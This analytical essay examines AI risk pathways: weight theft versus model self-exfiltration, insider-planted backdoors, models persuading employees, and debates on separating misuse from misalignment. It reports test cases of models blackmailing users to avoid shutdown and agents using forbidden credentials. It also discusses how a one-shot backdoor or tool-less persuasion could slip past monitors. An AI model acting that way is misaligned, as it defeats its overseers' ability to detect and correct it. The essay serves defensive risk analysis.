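The evidence that the limit holds is different for the thief and the model. The thief has to break in from outside, while the model may already be running on the company's network with passwords that staff gave it for other work. If outside hackers try and fail to reach the weights, they have tested the thief's route but perhaps not the model's, so testers also need to start inside the agent's environment, with its tools and permissions. Neither test covers an employee who helps the model, or a model that helps an employee.

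Once the weights are out, theft by a person and self-copying by a model again call for different responses. A thief has a motive, a location and perhaps a government that protects him, all of which police and diplomats can use. A model that has copied itself needs computers to run on, and their owners may not know they are hosting it, so the most useful response is to find those computers and shut them down.

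### An insider who plants a hidden aim

An employee with access to training could deliberately give a model a hidden aim. One way is to train in a "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. Anthropic calls misalignment "engineered" if a person or an AI system caused it on purpose, and "naturally emerging" otherwise. Misalignment would therefore also be engineered if an existing model deliberately corrupted its successor's training.

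Claim 8 of the August Risk Report is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, so Anthropic can limit the rest of its analysis to misalignment that emerges naturally. Anthropic argues that the way it trains its models would make it difficult to plant a capable backdoor undetected. It also argues that hardly anyone would want to, because people act in their own interest and a catastrophe would not serve it.

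The difficulty argument concerns the insider's opportunity and skill, and the self-interest argument concerns his motive. Neither is evidence about what a model with a planted aim could do or what permissions it would have.

Both arguments have weaknesses. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls Anthropic's case unsatisfying. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 8 is probably true, but he worries that the argument about difficulty is wrong and does not want to explain why in public. He objects to the argument about self-interest because a person can plant an aim for one purpose and get a much worse result. For example, an employee might secretly train a model to recommend his brother's software company and to hide the reason. He wouldn't want a catastrophe, but he would have taught the model to conceal its reasons from its overseers, and it might do the same in other matters.

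Anthropic's earlier statements also seem to conflict with the argument that backdoors are hard to plant. NDTV (2026) quotes the company's February report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which it expected backdoors from deliberate tampering with training data to be "especially difficult to catch". Backdoors could be hard both to plant and to find. In that case, the argument depends mainly on controls over who can change the training data, and only a little on testing the finished model.

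Planted aims would also weaken Anthropic's argument, elsewhere in the same report, that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts and that Anthropic's monitors would catch at least one. If, for illustration, monitors catch 30% of attempts, a model that makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of being caught. An insider could design a backdoor to act only once, which would reduce that chance to 30%.

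Claim 8 also affects the overall rating, because Anthropic adds the risk from engineered misalignment to the risk from naturally emerging misalignment. As Mowshowitz notes, if the first risk is "low", the total can't be "very low", however good the arguments about the second.

It is easiest to stop an insider from training a harmful aim into a model before or during training, when a second person can review changes to the data and the training code. After training, dismissing the insider doesn't remove the aim from the model's weights. The developer has to retrain the model or go back to a version from before the tampering, and limit what the model can do in the meantime. Banning customers would help only if one of them knew the input that triggers the behaviour.

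### A model that persuades people to act for it

The harmful aim can also start with the model. An agent that cannot open a locked database might convince an engineer who has the password that a repair requires opening it. The engineer means no harm but provides the access.

Evidence for this kind of case comes mostly from tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites the team's earlier finding that models in experimental scenarios would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Its new case studies include models that assist fraud and models that coach whistleblowers. A model that coaches someone has an effect through what that person does with its advice. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, Astra invented identities to win over a software project's developers. These results don't show how often a model would succeed with real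 people who had time to think or ask a colleague.

Monitoring may be weakest in these cases. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's report, the company's internal monitoring excludes any step in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that such a step can't be dangerous. If he is right, the monitoring would presumably miss a message meant to persuade an employee to do something, because the model needs no tool to write it and the employee would make the tool call that followed.

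Vetting the employee is weak protection, since an honest person can be fooled. Requiring two people to approve access to the database is stronger, especially if the second person hears the reasons from someone other than the model. If the person the model approaches is a criminal who likes the plan, the approval rule has to stop him too, and vetting matters again.

| Case | Whose aim | Whose capability | Whose opportunity | Limit that would break the chain |
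|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user directs an agent to attack | The user's | Mostly the model's, with the user's planning and software | The user's account, and the tools the user connects to the model | Blocking the model's outputs or closing the account |
| An outsider hijacks an agent | The outsider's | The agent's | The outsider's text reaches the agent, which has its owner's permissions | Fewer permissions for agents that read outside text |
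| A thief steals the weights | The thief's | The thief's, then the model's | A route to the weights from outside | Stopping the copying |
| A model copies itself out | The model's | The model's | A route to the weights from inside, and outside computers to run on | Stopping the copying; later, shutting down the hosts |
| An insider plants a hidden aim | The insider's, which the model then carries | The insider's skill at training, then the model's | The insider's access to training, and the model's permissions in use | Review of changes to training; later, retraining and limits on the model |
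| A model persuades people | The model's, which the person may share | The model's persuasion and the person's skills | A channel to someone with access | Approval by a second person |

### Ngo's case for dropping the division

The table doesn't cleanly separate misuse from misalignment, which might be a reason to drop the distinction. Ngo (2024) proposed dropping it, "in the spirit of a provocation", in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that drew on his earlier research at OpenAI. He noticed that speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are, but all included misuse and misalignment.

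Ngo's main argument is that once AI systems are agents rather than tools, a person who misuses one will tell it to do the harmful thing instead of doing it himself. He thinks that what happens after that will look much the same as if the AI system had decided to act by itself, and that the difference at the start may not be the best basis for classifying threats. GTG-1002, which came to light less than a year later, fits his description well.

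Ngo also argues that the technical work overlaps, and gives pairs of problems that he thinks are much alike:

- Developers need to monitor what models do, and they need to monitor what users do with models. Much of the infrastructure is the same.
- A deceptive model may behave well until something leads it to change course, and a model with a backdoor behaves well until it meets the input that triggers it. In both cases researchers are looking for inputs that make the model's behaviour change radically.
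- Models might pass each other hidden messages, a practice called steganography. Ngo sees this as one AI system giving another an input that makes it do something bad, which is what a person does with a jailbreak.

For governance, Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more. He says that most of the worst biological weapons have probably come from states, or will. Many people instead treat biological weapons as a misuse problem in which terrorists use a publicly released model, and conclude that developers shouldn't release model weights. But states will have AI systems whether or not companies release theirs, so someone worried about states might want more open release, to help the defenders. Misalignment also varies in scale. A misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that serves a million people or runs throughout a major military.

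Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems that tries to gain power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are examples. The humans or the AI systems might be in charge, or nobody might know which, but Ngo thinks this doesn't matter for most technical and governance work. People who worry about small coalitions will fear that AI is too widely available, while those who worry about large ones will fear that it is too concentrated. He hopes that using one concept for both would keep these two camps from splitting the field along party lines.

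### Why the first step still matters

Anthropic stopped GTG-1002's use of Claude by closing accounts. When OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, there was no account to close, so OpenAI had to stop the agents themselves. The attacks may have looked alike to the victims, but how each one started determined what the developer could do about it.

Whether the person or the model starts the harm also determines which evidence is relevant beforehand, since a good record of vetting customers doesn't show that the model won't cause harm on its own initiative. Readers of an argument about a misaligned coalition can't tell whether such a record is relevant unless they know which of the two would start.

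Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar conclusion from the study of catastrophes. They distinguish autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, which may have different causes and safeguards. Misuse, for instance, may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. They accept that the categories interact, but don't think this justifies combining them in one risk equation.

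Categories can remain separate even if some cases belong to more than one. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, and concentration of power among a few people as families of scenarios that can overlap. A dictator's use of a stolen model could belong to two of them.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both plan safeguards according to who the adversary is. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of DeepMind's approach, explains that the purpose of grouping risks is to find sets of pathways that similar measures can address. Ngo could accept that purpose and still disagree with grouping by adversary, because he thinks the measures are largely the same. The dispute is then about how much of the work overlaps in practice.

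Some defences clearly work against both malicious people and misaligned models. A cap on how much data can leave a building limits theft by either, and a method for finding hidden triggers would be valuable whether a person planted them or training produced them by accident. Monitoring overlaps less than it appears to. One logging system can record everything, but the people who respond to its alarms need to be able to close a suspicious customer's account or halt every copy of a suspicious agent. With an agent, they may also need to distrust a monitor built from the same model.

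Jailbreaks sent by people and hidden messages sent between models share a mechanism, but developers have to test for them differently. A developer can invite thousands of people to attempt jailbreaks and pay those who succeed. To find out whether its models pass each other hidden messages, the developer has to get the models to try, and they may sandbag.

Ngo's definition is also narrower than the division it is meant to replace. The Claude models that broke into real companies during tests were trying to finish an exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that they were seeking power. The overnight agent that uses a forbidden password to complete a repair isn't seeking power either. Neither case involves a misaligned coalition, yet both show the kind of misalignment that developers have seen in practice.

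### When alignment makes misuse easier

Another reason to keep two separate accounts of risk is that a measure can reduce one risk and increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the alignment tradeoff. They discuss AGI, which they define more strongly than Google DeepMind does, as a system superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. Such a system might take control from humanity if its goals differ from its designers', but if it faithfully pursues the goals of some group of people, that group could use it to dominate everybody else.

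They don't think the conflict follows from the meaning of the word "alignment". A system could be aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, so there would be nobody outside that group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system that matches only its operators' current goals is harder to misuse in a long-running plan than one that follows every change in their wishes, though it may drift into misalignment sooner.

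In practice, however, they think that several current techniques probably raise the risk of misuse. They argue that an unaligned system is too unpredictable to be much use to a criminal, and that alignment training makes it reliable. GTG-1002 offers some support. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Training a model to be more honest would help ordinary customers, but it would also remove that obstacle.

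How much a technique adds to the risk depends on who can use it, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish several levels of access:

- Anyone who can send the model requests can try a jailbreak, and benefits from whatever helpfulness the developer has trained into it.
- A customer whom the developer allows to train the model further can use human feedback, the most common alignment method, to change the model's behaviour for his own purposes.
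- Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs, needs access to the inside of the model. For now only the designers have this, unless somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

A hypothetical calculation shows why access matters. In the earlier example with a million customers, the developer expected two attacks a year by users and one harmful act by its own agents. Suppose a new training method halves the agents' harmful acts but also makes the model more reliable, so that malicious users succeed 30% more often.

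| | One million accounts | Fifty vetted firms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by users, before and after | 2 → 2.6 | 0.02 → 0.026 |
| Harmful acts by the agents, before and after | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Total, before and after | 3 → 3.1 | 1.02 → 0.526 |

The same method makes the public service slightly more dangerous and nearly halves the risk of the restricted one.

The strongest objection is that developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which tends to reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that users regularly get around this training, and that a little further training can remove it. They worry most about a system that alignment has made controllable but that doesn't reliably resist people with bad intentions. Corrigibility, another common goal of safety research, lets people correct a system's goals from outside, so the wrong people might be able to change them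 too.

They admit that the argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques. They also name measures that should reduce both risks, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. These include slowing races between developers, independent risk assessments before release, compulsory reporting of safety cases, and checks on customers' identities. The technical work they favour is research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when somebody tries to manipulate it.

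### Which parts survive

Ngo's argument is strongest from the victim's point of view. When an AI agent attacks a company's server, the company usually can't tell whether a spy sent the agent or a test went wrong, and it can do much the same things either way, such as repairing the flaw, changing the passwords and cutting the connection. Hugging Face had no more control over OpenAI's agents than GTG-1002's targets had over Claude. People who defend hospitals or power grids have good reason to plan for "hostile agents" without asking where they came from.

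He is also right about scale. Closing accounts would do lasting damage to a small-time criminal who depended on one company's model, but a state-sponsored group can switch to another model and may eventually steal or build one. The limits that work against such a group are therefore mostly those built into the systems it attacks.

The claim that it rarely matters who is in charge is weaker, as the case of the planted aim shows. Suppose a developer finds that its model secretly favours one supplier. If an employee planted the preference, the other models he worked on are suspect, but a model trained by another team may be fine. If the preference emerged from ordinary training, every model trained the same way is suspect, and dismissing an employee would not help. The developer has to find out who, if anyone, intended the result before it knows which models to withdraw.

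Planning by adversary still helps a developer choose evidence, provided that the developer can list more than one adversary for the same event. To defend the repair agent against hijacking, the developer needs people who write hostile text and a check on the agent's permissions. To defend against planted aims, it needs to vet and supervise its staff and test the finished model. If the misuse team looks only at customers and the misalignment team looks only at aims that emerge by accident, neither will look for an employee who plants an aim in the model.

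Whether alignment helps a malicious person depends on whether he is giving the model its instructions or trying to override someone else's. If he directs the agent, the alignment tradeoff remains, because a more reliable agent serves him better. But a repair agent that follows its owner's wishes and ignores orders hidden in a bug report is both better aligned and harder for an outsider to misuse.
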